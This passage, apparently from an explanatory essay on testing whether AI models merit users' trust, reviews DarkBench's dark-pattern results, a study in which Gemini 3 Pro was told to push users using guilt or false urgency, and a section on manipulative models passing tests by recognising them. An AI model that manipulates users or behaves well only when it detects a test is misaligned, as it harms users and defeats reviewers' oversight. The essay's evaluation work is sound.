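None of the best-known published evaluations tests whether users' trust is warranted, though some come closer than others. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models with 660 prompts designed to elicit "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that manipulate users. The six categories include pretending to be the user's friend, claiming human qualities, favouring the developer's products, and changing the meaning of a text while summarizing it. Three of the 14 models also judged all the replies.

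On average, 48% of the replies contained the dark pattern that the prompt invited. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. False friendship appeared in 77% of the relevant replies, human qualities in 35%, and sycophancy in 13%. The rate for sycophancy was far lower than in Cheng and colleagues' study, so a low score means little unless readers know how the researchers defined and provoked sycophancy.

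A model could plausibly win undeserved trust by feigning friendship or human qualities, and Kran and colleagues cite research in which human-like features increased trust. But DarkBench involved no users, so it measures how often a model uses such methods when a prompt encourages them, not how much trust they gain. Other categories have little to do with trust, such as the one covering willingness to produce harmful material like advice on committing crimes.

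Google DeepMind (2025) treats manipulation as a possible source of severe harm. In September 2025 it added manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels at which a model may need extra safeguards. The definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that somebody could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts. Google DeepMind (2026) still describes this level as "exploratory". xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation as one of three dual-use capabilities, along with cybersecurity and help with weapons of mass destruction.

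Evaluations of this kind mainly test what a malicious person could do with a model. But a model given a trust objective might manipulate its own users without being asked. For example, a model that couldn't help anyone swing an election might still make a lonely user dependent on it.

Akbulut and colleagues' study, which gives the methods behind the manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro, partly addresses this because the model itself tried to influence people. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model for at least five exchanges, while a comparison group read cards that also favoured one side. The model had hidden instructions to push people towards one option. In one condition, the instructions also told it to use manipulative methods, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, and in the other they told it not to deceive anyone.

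Another language model judged 30.3% of the tested model's replies about public policy to be manipulative in the first condition and 8.8% in the second. Yet the openly manipulative instructions usually changed people's beliefs and actions no more than the others did. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with smaller changes, while maligning other people was associated with larger ones. These are only correlations, but they suggest a reviewer can't estimate the harm by counting manipulative phrases.

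The study shows less about trust. A participant who comes to favour high-speed rail may have heard a good argument and trust the chatbot no more than before. The survey asked about trust in AI in general, and only after the task. The study also had no comparison chatbot without a hidden goal. Still, Akbulut and colleagues came close to running a disclosure test, since every participant learned the truth in a debriefing with a video and a compulsory quiz. If they had asked participants how much they trusted this chatbot just before and just after the debriefing, they would have seen how much of that trust survived. The researchers leave the exploitation of vulnerable people to future work, so the group test would need a new study.

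A model's willingness to persuade on request is an even less direct measure of whether it has earned users' trust. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people on extreme topics such as radicalization, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Refusing to argue for terrorism is a good sign, but a model that refuses can still flatter its users.

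### When the model recognizes the test

A manipulative system can pass a test by behaving well whenever it recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose that 30% of the systems a reviewer might receive are manipulative. Her test catches 90% of the manipulative systems that don't recognize the test and none of those that do, and it passes 95% of honest systems. The table shows how much she learns from a pass.

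| Chance that a manipulative system recognizes the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a system which passes is manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 55% | 20% |
| 90% | 91% | 29% |

At 90%, a pass barely changes her estimate from the 30% she started with, though a failure is still informative. Repeating the test helps only if the system might recognize one version and miss another. If it has a 50% chance of recognizing each of ten tests, independently of the others, a manipulative system will pass all ten about once in 400 times. If the same clue gives all ten away, it will pass them all half the time.

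The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, lists harmful manipulation under misuse and tracks "stealth and situational awareness" under misalignment. A reviewer should read the results for both together, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model is skilled at recognizing tests.

Published prompts are particularly easy to recognize, and developers can train on them. Kran and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models against DarkBench to remove dark patterns. This may well improve the models, but a good score on the same prompts would then be poor evidence of how they behave elsewhere, so a reviewer needs prompts the developer has never seen. Simulated users aren't a safe substitute for people. Gemini 3 Pro used more manipulative methods in Akbulut and colleagues' synthetic dialogues than with real participants, probably because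 the simulated people behaved differently.

It matters less if the model recognizes the cause test, because the reviewer has fixed the answers in advance and the model has no chance to adapt. For the disclosure and recovery tests, the reviewer can sample ordinary conversations after they have ended, so the model has no test to recognize during them. Users have to agree to this, but the developer can ask them when they sign up, as long as the model can't see who has agreed.
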